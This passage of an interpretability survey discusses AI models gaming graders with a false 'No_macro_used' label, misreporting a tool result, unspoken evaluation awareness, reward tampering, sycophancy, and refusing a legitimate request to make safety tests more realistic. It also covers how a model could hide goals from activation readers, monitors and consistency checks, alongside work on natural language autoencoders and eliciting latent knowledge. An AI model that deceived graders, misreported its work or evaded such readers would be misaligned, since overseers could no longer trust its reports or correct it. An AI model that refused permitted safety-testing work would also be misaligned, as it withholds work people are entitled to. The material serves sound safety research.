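NLAs take a lot of compute to train, so developers would like to keep using one after they update the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that NLAs transfer well between versions of a model, but had not studied this carefully. In October 2026, Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this transfer with the NLAs Anthropic released for four open models. For each model, they measured how well the original NLA reconstructed the activations of 20 fine-tuned copies with different secret words.

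They also measured how far the fine-tuning had moved the activations:

shift = average of ‖*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)‖² / average of ‖*h*(original) − *h̄*‖²

A shift of 0 means fine-tuning changed nothing, and a shift of 1 means it moved an activation about as far as the typical spread between unrelated neutral prompts. The table compares prompts that demand the secret word with neutral ones. The changes in FVE are relative to the original model.

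| Target model | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.09 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | 0.18 | −0.08 |

The old NLA worked about as well as before on the three smaller models. It got much worse on Llama-3.3-70B, but its FVE had started so high that it still did about as well as the Qwen NLA does on its own model. Llama's activations moved further than the other models' activations, and its NLA also lost more accuracy for the same amount of movement. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

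Fine-tuning moved the activations three to five times as far on prompts about the secret as on neutral prompts. An NLA that hasn't been retrained since the fine-tuning is therefore likely to be least accurate where the model has changed most, and an auditor who checked it only on everyday text could miss this. The researchers recommend measuring the shift before reusing an NLA, which takes little compute. The shift is only a rough guide, since Gemma-3-27B had a fairly large one but its FVE fell little. The experiment with false warm starts also showed that a stable FVE doesn't guarantee that the NLA's statements are true.

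The old NLAs also helped identify broader changes in behaviour, but with less success. Three copies of Qwen2.5-7B had each learned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent read descriptions of the difference between each copy and the original, and a judge graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 1.80 when it could only chat with the models, 2.67 with an NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, an older method that needs no training. The NLA's descriptions usually opened with the type of text, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure", and mentioned the subject only in passing. The agent saw the same labels repeatedly and took them for the main finding. Reading for recurring themes has this weakness because a theme may recur only because the NLA tends to produce it. Two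 of the secret words, "book" and "song", also appeared in descriptions of unrelated models. Comparing several fine-tuned models would expose both problems.

Starting a new NLA from the fine-tuned model can help or hurt an audit. In the hidden-objective audit, the NLA could name the Oxford study partly because it began as a copy of the model that had been trained on information about it. An NLA for the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would have lacked that information. However, activation oracles trained on a secretive model became worse at naming its secret. This didn't happen with the Haiku NLA, but an auditor with enough compute could run one reader started from the original model and another from the fine-tuned model, then check where they differ.

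### NLAs in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic releases each major model with a system card describing the tests it ran. In the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic named activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools for investigating the model. Attribution graphs estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the same audit. The NLAs helped explain why the model sometimes answered English questions in other languages and why it misreported a tool's result.

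The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which an NLA suggested a motive. The model had to complete a task without macros, but it used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was thinking about how a grader would see this and regarded the variable as a way to mislead the grader. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's text. The macro and the false label were visible in the script, so the NLA added only the claim about intent, a kind of claim that neither the reconstruction score nor the text can confirm.

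Later system cards continue to report thoughts that the models leave unspoken. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading, which were "not always verbalized". It also reported, based on its interpretability analyses, that when the model took reckless actions for a user, it was aware that they were transgressive. Anthropic also found significantly more open statements of such thoughts in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, as one limitation of its case that the company's models are safe, that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

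For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic used a different measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages aren't comparable with the ones for Opus 4.6, because that measure counted a single mention of a benchmark, whether or not the model acted on it.

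cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that notices a test and behaves as it would anyway poses little problem for the results, while one that cheats a fifth as often, as Fable 5.2 did after the added line, makes them hard to trust. An NLA can help find the transcripts in which a model may have suspected a test. To learn how far the suspicion improved its behaviour, researchers have to run the same task with the suspicion raised or lowered and compare what the model does.

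## Whether a model could learn to describe itself misleadingly

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test might also give a better account of itself when it expects someone to read the account. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied a version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, before any of the readers in the earlier sections existed. They asked how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. In their thought experiment, ordinary training produces false answers even though nobody intends to deceive anyone.

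### The diamond and the camera

An AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people, then carries them out. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

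To predict that a tampered camera will show a diamond, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on situations simple enough that people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully when people can't be sure.

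Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and answers with that.

| Situation | In the training data? | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
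|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it after secretly tampering with the camera | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters get the same score in training, so the score gives the developers no reason to expect one rather than the other. But if the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator can score higher. Suppose they mislabel 1% of 10,000 questions in a predictable way. The direct translator matches 9,900 labels, while the human simulator can match all 10,000.

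### Why harder questions may not help

The developers could try to include situations that fool most people. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to trick other people, and then labels the results. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss it, so a reporter that imitates this observer will lose points.

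But a reporter could imitate a more thorough observer who checks all 100. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

Other proposals are meant to improve the labellers' understanding. AI assistants could teach them more about the world, but a network might discover things through training much more efficiently than anyone could explain them. The labellers could instead adopt the predictor's model of the world, but that model might have no part that corresponds to "diamond", which would leave them unable to label anything. However well informed the labellers become, a reporter can imitate someone with exactly their knowledge.

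Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a version of this result. They define an honest answer *y* to a question about *Y* as the one the model itself considers most probable:

Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the model observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the model observes), for every other answer *ŷ*

The probabilities come from the model's own picture of the world, so an honest answer can be wrong. An evaluator rewards whichever answer it considers most likely. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every model that performs optimally will imitate the evaluator. If it makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator, as long as the training method doesn't favor some equally well-performing models over others.

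For example, an engineer might label pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and get every label right. A model trained on these labels could learn to predict either whether code is correct or whether this engineer would call it correct. The two predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

The proviso about preferences limits the result, because real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, and honesty might be one of the easy ones. The theorem shows that feedback about answers alone cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not show how likely training is to go wrong. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. That assumption is doubtful for self-descriptions, since a model may have no internal state that corresponds neatly to "wanting to deceive".

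### Penalties for the wrong kind of reporter

If we can't tell the reporters apart by their answers, we might be able to by their inner workings. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to penalize the human simulator during training.

The simplest way to favor a translator over a simulator is to penalize complexity. A translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, while a simulator needs a working model of human reasoning. But the dictionary grows with the predictor while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the penalty could end up favoring the simulator. If the predictor represented a room as individual atoms, for example, the dictionary would need a long definition just for the number of people in it.

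A penalty on computing time looks more promising, because the translator can save time by looking up results that the predictor has already worked out. The penalty would fail if simulating a person were fast enough on the training questions. The team could not rule out that some set of questions would be hard enough for honest answers to take less time than simulating a person.

They also considered penalising reporters that depend on the later stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor should work out what happens to the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so a translator could answer sooner. But suppose a robber disables the camera first and steals the diamond only if the theft will go unnoticed. Once the camera is disabled, people will believe the diamond is safe, even if the predictor hasn't yet worked out whether the robber takes it. A reporter could reduce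 its penalty by answering "Yes" at that point.

Another idea is to penalise a reporter that would work equally well with many different predictors. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares this to testing a Chinese translator whom you suspect of making things up by playing a recording in Klingon, which an honest translator could not translate. But a dishonest reporter could avoid the penalty by learning to recognise the predictor it expects and producing nonsense for any other.

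In early 2022 the organisation offered prizes for new solutions and received 197 proposals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one winning idea, which was to require similar answers for similar situations. If a thief raises a screen in front of the camera faster in each theft, until the camera misses it, the simulator's answer flips between two nearly identical thefts, but the translator's doesn't. The objection is that the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes the activations slightly but the meaning a lot, so an honest reporter's answers could jump too.

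These objections are all worst cases. The team wanted a method that works however a network turns out, so they rejected any method if they found one plausible way it could fail. They admit that some of their examples are unrealistic, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. Their work is a good reason not to treat a high score on checkable questions as proof of honesty, but it doesn't measure how often training produces a simulator in practice.

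### From the diamond to the model itself

Christiano and colleagues deliberately asked about the outside world rather than about what the AI was trying to do, because people at least agree on what it means for a diamond to be missing. Self-interpretation involves harder questions about the model itself, where there is less agreement on what would make an answer true. Denamganaï points out that any experiment that labels a description of an activation as true or false must either solve this problem or assume an answer to it.

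The same ambiguity applies to the reporter and to the activation readers in earlier sections. An adapter trained on automatic labels could learn to report what a feature encodes or to predict what the labelling model would write about it. The first stage of NLA training teaches the verbalizer to write what Claude would guess from the text, whether or not the activation contains that information.

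A misleading description could come about in three ways, which require very different things of the model.

| Route | What the model must know | How the description goes wrong | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Nothing about its audience | The reader fills gaps with plausible text | None |
| Pleasing a judge | What the judge tends to accept | Training on the judge's scores shapes the reader | A higher score |
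| Strategic concealment | That people may inspect it, and roughly how | The target words the description itself, or its activations lead a separate reader astray | A goal that discovery would threaten |

The evidence for confabulation is by far the strongest. Readers have named the wrong countries for invented people and the wrong kings for texts, with no sign of a motive. Barez and colleagues add that models may tend to confirm a hypothesis put to them, whatever their actual computation, and may contradict themselves when someone rephrases the question. Rewards for helpful replies could also encourage confabulation, since a convincing explanation seems more helpful than admitting that the model can't tell.

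An auditor usually can't tell from a misleading description how the model learned to give it. The oracles that learned not to mention a secret word had no reason to protect it, but their answers looked the same as if they had been hiding it.

### Writing for the judge

The human simulator is an example of the second route. It gets its score by matching what people believe, which doesn't require wanting to deceive anyone. Barez and colleagues warn that a model trained on users' approval might explain itself in ways that users like, and that models may learn to give explanations that look safe enough to pass a filter.

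Training models for approval already distorts their ordinary answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that preference training can make a model sycophantic, and that OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o model when its flattery frustrated users. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which training models to exploit simple flaws in their rewards led to more serious failures, including tampering with the reward itself.

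These findings concern how models treat users and rewards, not whether they describe their internal states truthfully. The same tendency could corrupt a model's self-description only if someone graded the description and held false beliefs about the model.

The introspection adapters meet only the first of these conditions. Their second training stage rewarded reports that a judge scored as accurate, but the judge had the correct answers because the researchers had implanted the behaviours, so the reports that scored well were the accurate ones. If a model also had a behaviour that nobody had implanted or noticed, an accurate report of it would look invented and lose points.

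### Hiding something on purpose

Strategic concealment requires the most of a model. The model needs a goal that discovery would threaten, some idea that people inspect its internals, and a way to affect the description they receive. If it answers questions about itself, it writes that description directly. If a separate reader describes its activations, the model would have to produce activations that mislead the reader while still carrying out the hidden computation.

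The Claude Mythos Preview transcript with the false "No_macro_used" label shows something like this motive, since an NLA described the label as an attempt to mislead the grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report unspoken reasoning about grading in this model's training transcripts. *Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment tests in the system card, describes such cases as occasional. It also reports that internal signs of concealment and rule-breaking regularly appeared when the model misbehaved, even when its written reasoning contained no hint of them. The tests found no coherent misaligned goals.

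If the NLA was right about the motive, the model made a false statement about its work to whoever was grading it. That is different from making a false statement about its activations. Nothing in the case suggests that the model knew about the NLA or tried to influence it.

The case also can't show how often a reader would catch such a lie, and neither can a collection of similar successes. If the NLA had described the label as ordinary bookkeeping, its description would have given the auditors nothing to report. They might still have noticed the macro in this script, but if the lie had left no trace in the output, the failure would have gone unrecorded.

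In small stress tests, researchers have made methods for reading a model's internal states give misleading results, so the possibility isn't purely theoretical. Barez and colleagues rate introspective methods as having low robustness to deception. They give a high rating to a full causal analysis of the model, but nobody can yet do that for a large model.

### A reader with nothing to gain

One reason not to worry too much about concealment is how an NLA learns. Its verbalizer is rewarded only for close reconstruction, so the reward doesn't depend on what the target said, what a judge would like to hear, or whether anyone catches the target doing something wrong. The target's weights also stay fixed while the NLA trains, so the target never learns which activations would fool the NLA. If the target writes a lie, the verbalizer gets no reward for repeating it, but may get some for describing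 the plan behind it.

This is a good answer to the worry about pleasing a judge. It also seems to mean that the theorem Friedl and colleagues proved doesn't apply to NLAs, since that theorem concerns an evaluator's feedback on the model's answers. The smallest trained readers have a separate safeguard, because an adapter with few parameters has little capacity to learn a special rule for the states that matter.

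A reader that begins as a copy of a secretive model might inherit its secrecy, but there is some evidence against this. The NLA built from the Haiku 3.5 model with the hidden objective named that objective, even though the model had been trained to conceal it. Fine-tuning also seems to have loosened the censorship in the oracle built from Qwen3. In both cases the secrecy was a habit in how the model answered people, which fine-tuning for a new task may easily disrupt. Secrecy that was part of how the model represents its plans might survive better.

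Training may not reward a reader for telling the truth, even if it doesn't reward lying. Several entrants in the 2022 contest proposed rewarding a reporter when another model could use its answers to guess the predictor's activations, which is close to how an NLA works. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter could pass information through its phrasing. Entrants responded by removing differences in wording and requiring the answers to agree with one another.

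The harder objection was that a reporter could still pass information through details that nothing else determines. If nobody can check what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can output any description of it, and the other model can learn to decode that description. The same is true wherever the observations leave several possibilities open, such as when someone may have tampered with a camera. The organisation considered this an additional pessimistic assumption and gave such proposals prizes. But an NLA did reconstruct activations well from almost entirely false statements, which suggests that the assumption is plausible.

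Training also gives an NLA little reward for mentioning small things. Suppose a hidden goal accounts for 0.1% of the variance in the activations. Describing it perfectly would raise the fraction of variance explained by at most 0.001, perhaps from 0.700 to 0.701. With only a few hundred tokens available, the verbalizer could probably explain more variance by describing something else, so the goal would stay hidden even if the target did nothing to hide it.

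The argument that the target gains nothing also depends on how developers use the descriptions. If they penalise the target whenever the reader reports a bad plan, the target can avoid the penalty by making fewer bad plans or by making plans that the reader misses. The penalty would give the target an incentive and a source of feedback that it didn't have before.

### Rewarding a confession

Developers can also try to train honesty directly. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had a model answer and then report separately on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and its score did not affect the reward for the answer. A model that had cheated could therefore get more reward by admitting it, while keeping any reward it had gained by cheating.

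Barez and colleagues cite this study as one of those in which models trained to disclose hidden objectives or misalignment did so with high accuracy. They think such results suggest that some failures of self-explanation come from current training methods rather than a fundamental limit on what models can report.

The method removes an important reason to lie, since an admission normally counts against a model. But someone still has to judge the confession. In the Mythos case, a judge could check a statement such as "I used a macro and labelled the script as if I hadn't" by reading the script, but could not check "I did it to fool the grader" in the same way. A model that learned to confess only what the judge could find out would score as well as one that confessed everything, just as the two reporters in the vault score equally.

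Honesty might still be easier to learn than imitating the judge, and it might last. Many researchers hope that a model that becomes honest early in training will need only small adjustments to stay honest, while switching to imitation would take a large one. The Alignment Research Center considered a version of this idea in which developers train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors.

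Its objection is that a stronger predictor may develop an entirely new way of representing the world alongside the old one. The honest reporter would have no translation for the new representations, and adding a human simulator for them could be easier than learning to translate them. The model would then be honest about only some of what it knows. An auditor would find this particularly hard to notice because the model would have a long record of truthful confessions.

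### Can a consistent account be false?

Pres and colleagues propose training models to be consistent with themselves. Standard training scores each answer separately. They would instead score groups of related answers with a consistency function φ. For a self-description, the function compares what the model says about itself with what it does:

φ(description, behaviour) = 0 if they agree, and −1 if they don't

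A model might predict that it would refuse one request and accept another, and researchers could test this by making both requests. Training could then change either the description or the behaviour so that the two match. Often nobody has to supply a correct answer, because the model's behaviour provides it.

Pres and colleagues argue that deception becomes harder to sustain as checks become more varied, and that a model trained to explain itself faithfully might report that it intends to deceive. But they concede that consistency "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty", and that a model could follow a coherent policy of appearing aligned under scrutiny.

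The formula makes it easy to see why. If a true description and a false one predict the same behaviour on every input tested, both score 0. Consistency can rule out a falsehood only if some test separates it from the truth. Suppose a model writes insecure code when it sees a particular phrase, and describes itself as always writing secure code. If the phrase occurs in one of every ten million prompts, the chance that 100,000 random checks include it is

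1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

So the false description would get a perfect score 99% of the time. A false account of a motive can go undetected even without a rare trigger. "I refused because the request was harmful" and "I refused because I suspected a test" both predict a refusal in every test the model recognises. To tell them apart, researchers would need a harmful request that doesn't look like a test.

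Asking more questions about the same story may not help much. Comparing a hundred answers in all 4,950 pairs would probably expose a model that invented each answer separately, but a model that derived them all from one false picture of itself would pass every comparison. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that strong pressure for consistency could encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, which might also help it recognise when people are testing it. They cite a study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in some test models, so the training can also reinforce an existing fault.

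Consistency checks could still make lying harder. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing two nearly identical situations, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering. A human simulator would report only the obvious tampering, and the difference would expose it. To avoid being exposed, it would have to check each answer against those it would give in other situations, without knowing which ones the auditor will choose. There are so many possible combinations that telling the truth might take less computation.

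They suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. But they call their argument "very far from watertight" and think that some set of checks might give honesty a large advantage. The best candidates are probably checks whose results are hard to predict from a judge's beliefs. Pres and colleagues include one such check, in which the model predicts how its answer will change when researchers replace part of its internal state. Even this check has a shortcut. The Qwen3-8B reader trained on the task scored almost as well when it never received the replacement activation.

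## Checking self-descriptions against other methods

A model that describes itself falsely but consistently can pass any check that only compares its answers with one another. An auditor therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the model's own description. Researchers used such evidence in two investigations in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, they traced the computation behind a false report, and in the other, they found a likely cause in the training data.

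### A tool result the model did not report

Automated behavioural tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what a tool returned when the result was wrong or surprising. In the example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examine, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its system prompt told it to report results accurately.

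According to Anthropic's system card, an initial analysis found that features for bugs and deception were active, which led the team to suspect that the model had set out to deceive the user about the tool. The model might instead have used its own answer without intending to deceive.

The NLA's descriptions supported the more innocent explanation. They suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and returned to that answer when it wrote its reply. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, not earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to mislead.

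They then used an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced a particular output. To build one, researchers break the model's activations on a transcript into features. They estimate each feature's influence from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the feature became slightly stronger. Roughly,

contribution ≈ strength of the feature × change in the output per unit of strength

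The same calculation estimates how much one feature affects a later one, which links the features into a graph.

In the graph, an "ends in 92" feature, active on the tool's result, pushed the model towards 492. An "ends in 91" feature, already active when the model read the question, pushed it towards 491 and had the stronger effect. The graph is evidence about what produced the answer, whereas the descriptions could show at most what the model represented. But the graph is still an estimate, and it includes only features in the dictionary. A more direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see whether the model then reports 492.

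The agreement between the two methods is also weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the descriptions as the hypothesis and the graph as the test, but the system card, published three months earlier, credits the graph with revealing the innocent explanation. The card quotes a reader's output only for the tokens after the false report: "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." An auditor with only that sentence could easily have concluded that the model had planned the deception.

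### English prompts, Russian replies

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. The model replied in Russian to one distressed user who was drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room.

The reader's descriptions mentioned Russian before the message reached "vodka", the most obvious cue for a Russian reply. On the word "next", the reader wrote that "the text opens with Russian". On "sitting", it described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. An SAE feature for Russia also began firing on "next". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

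They then searched the descriptions of five transcripts, each with a switch into a different language. The language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions long before the switch, while other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the reader was not mentioning foreign languages at random.

This suggested that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, which would teach the model to guess a user's "real" language from slight cues. The team searched the training data and found such examples.

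The hypothesis came from the self-description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question to an activation oracle that would have produced the same observation. The search showed that the malformed examples existed. To show that these examples caused the switching, the team would have to retrain the model without them, but the prediction was so specific that a coincidence seems unlikely.

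The description "The text opens with Russian" is false, so a checker that compared descriptions with the prompt would have counted it as a confabulation. Yet it was one of the most useful things the reader wrote, because it reflected what the model had inferred.

### What the other methods add

Behavioural tests revealed the tool problem, and the champagne test ruled out the obvious explanation for the Russian reply. They are the most direct way to find out whether a model would act differently in a different situation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites a study in which several ways of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. An auditor can find out by running the edited prompt. But behavioural tests can't distinguish between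 two motives that lead to the same behaviour in every test.

Developers can run probes on every token and measure their error rate on labelled examples. But a probe detects only the property someone chose in advance, and it can go out of date as the model is trained further. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, the accuracy of probes for a small model fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The model's activations still contained the information, and realigning the old and new activations restored the probes' accuracy without new labels.

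Inspecting the training data can show where a behaviour came from and which data to remove, and it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. But the auditor needs access to the data and some idea of what to search for. In the hidden-objective audit, agents with access to all the data often searched data from the wrong stage of training.

### Four ways to validate a self-report

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues set out four procedures for validating what a model reports about itself:

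- Causal intervention: researchers change the state that the report names and see whether the output changes as the report implies.
- Agreement across methods: they look for the same state with probes, SAE features or an analysis of the model's circuits.
- Stability under rewording: they repeat the question in other words, or sample several answers, and compare the results.
- Calibration: they compare the model's confidence in its reports with how often the reports are right.

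The procedures help with different limits of self-interpretation.

| Procedure | Description covers only part of the computation | Relevant feature gets no description | Description is misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal intervention | Shows whether the described part matters | No help | Helps if the false account predicts the wrong effect |
| Agreement across methods | Can reveal other parts | Helps if the other method has different gaps | Helps if the other method doesn't rely on the reader |
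| Stability under rewording | No help | Another wording may draw out an omission | Catches only unstable falsehoods |
| Calibration | No help | No help | Shows how far to trust reports like those tested |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues causally tested a description that named a motive. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a reward function that favoured even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, while the NLA's descriptions described the model as knowing that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. This supports the description, though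 the behaviour was fragile and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

Rewording a question can expose some unreliable answers. When the same team fine-tuned NLAs to answer questions, simple rewording moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. One example compares "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question that suggests ethical concern as the reason, so some of the difference may come from that hint rather than the rewording. Consistent answers can also be wrong, because an NLA with a fixed bias will make the same mistake however the question is worded.

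Calibration requires cases with known answers. If a model misdescribes only a few dangerous states, its confidence could look well calibrated on everything else.

Barez and colleagues consider self-reports suited to generating hypotheses and to triage, or quickly choosing which inputs or parts of a model to study more closely. Bazzani and Mossing give an example from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers used NLAs to find transcripts in which the model seemed to be thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

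Self-reports alone can't show that a model has no hidden objective, as the survey's authors point out, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an investigation would find it 13% of the time, as in the hidden-objective audit. Even if the investigation never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would lower the probability only to

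0.10 × 0.87 / (0.10 × 0.87 + 0.90) ≈ 0.088, or about 9%.

Other methods also have trouble showing that something is absent. Opus 4.6 refused a legitimate request to make safety tests look more realistic, claiming that this would undermine them. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether this reason was a cover story. They found features for harmful requests active on the user's prompt, which is good evidence that the model really represented the request as harmful. They also found no features for concealment beyond those already active on the prompt, but this is weaker evidence because the dictionary of features may not have included one for this kind of concealment.

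### When two checks miss the same problem

Combining methods helps only if they miss different problems. Suppose, as an invented example, that an auditor tests a reader and a probe on 1,000 problems, and each misses 20% of them. If the misses are independent, the probe also misses 20% of the 200 problems that the reader missed:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%

Now suppose the probe misses three quarters of what the reader missed:

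0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, or 15%

The probe now finds only 50 of the reader's 200 misses. It still misses 20% of all problems, because it misses just 50 of the 800 that the reader found. An auditor who tested each method separately would get the same two scores in both cases and could wrongly expect the pair to miss 4%.

To find out, the auditor has to measure how often both checks miss the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a coincident-failure ratio for a similar problem, where one AI system writes software and another checks it. For two checks, the ratio would be the joint miss rate divided by the rate expected if the checks were independent. It is 1 for independent checks and 0.15 / 0.04 = 3.75 in the example. The paper recommends testing with both known flaws and flawless controls, and reporting each type of flaw separately, because two systems can fail together on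 one type and independently on another. An auditor could plant hidden goals, triggers and false reports, and calculate a ratio for each.

Language models often fail on the same cases. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model each had to infer something about a teammate. For Claude models, all three were wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Most of the excess came from cases that were harder for all the models, so mixing different models removed only part of the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

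These results concern ordinary answers, but activation readers may have even more in common. Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt they gave Claude to produce the warm-start text "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. Two NLAs trained on that text could share Claude's assumptions about what a model thinks about. Two adapters trained on the same automatic labels could both miss whatever the labelling model missed. Even an SAE and an NLA, which work very differently, will both miss information that isn't present at the layer they read.

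Barez and colleagues warn that an automated labeller can repeat the same error across every feature it describes. If developers then use those labels to improve the models that write the next set, the error may become stronger. Among other safeguards, they suggest having people review a random sample of descriptions, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks flagged.

### Rewarding descriptions that pass a test

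A test of descriptions can also provide a training signal. Pepper and colleagues trained their adapters to imitate existing labels, but they propose "RL from internal rewards", in which a model would describe one of its features and the description's hit rate in generation scoring would be the reward.

The gain could be substantial, because researchers would no longer need a good label for every feature. Pepper and colleagues also found that the insertion strength that best reproduced the labels often did not have the best generation score, so training directly on the score might produce better descriptions.

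But training on the generation score would also reward descriptions with flaws the test can't detect. For example, a description that left out a backdoor trigger could still earn the full reward. If training could also change the target model, it could more easily raise the score by making a feature fire on every text. Any description of that feature would then be confirmed, because even a weak activation counts as a hit. Freezing the target would prevent this. Whether or not the target is frozen, a high generation score after such training would be weaker evidence, and an auditor would need a test that wasn't used in the reward.

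Bazzani and Mossing tried a related reward on NLAs for Qwen3-8B. After 500 steps of training, they added 50 steps in which a judge model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate, and most other scores did not clearly fall. However, the NLAs became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had added to the activations.

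When this reward was used throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Vague claims are harder to prove false, so the reader could improve its accuracy by conveying less. A reward based on the text would also discourage statements like "the text opens with Russian", even when they correctly describe the target's mistaken belief.

The ordinary reconstruction reward has a similar problem. During the first 100 steps of the same experiments, the NLAs became better at revealing a book's historical period and the method behind a maths answer. Both abilities then declined while reconstruction kept improving.

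### Training the target to be readable

Researchers could instead train the target model so that its activations are easier to read. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, published in July 2026, does this with a method called RECAP. It attaches simple linear classifiers to one of the target's layers and trains them together with the target:

total loss = language-modelling loss + *w* × classifier loss

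In the experiments on Pythia-160M, the classifiers had to detect whether chosen words had appeared in the recent text. The weight *w* sets how much this detection counts relative to predicting the next token. RECAP trains the target model to keep the chosen information in a form that a linear classifier can read, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged.

| Measure on Pythia-160M | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
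|---|---|---|
| New probe detects 64 chosen words (AUC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Share of a new NLA's word claims that are true | 6% | 44% |
| Probe separates the NLA's true and false claims (AUC) | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| The same, after deliberate tampering | 0.51 | 0.95 |

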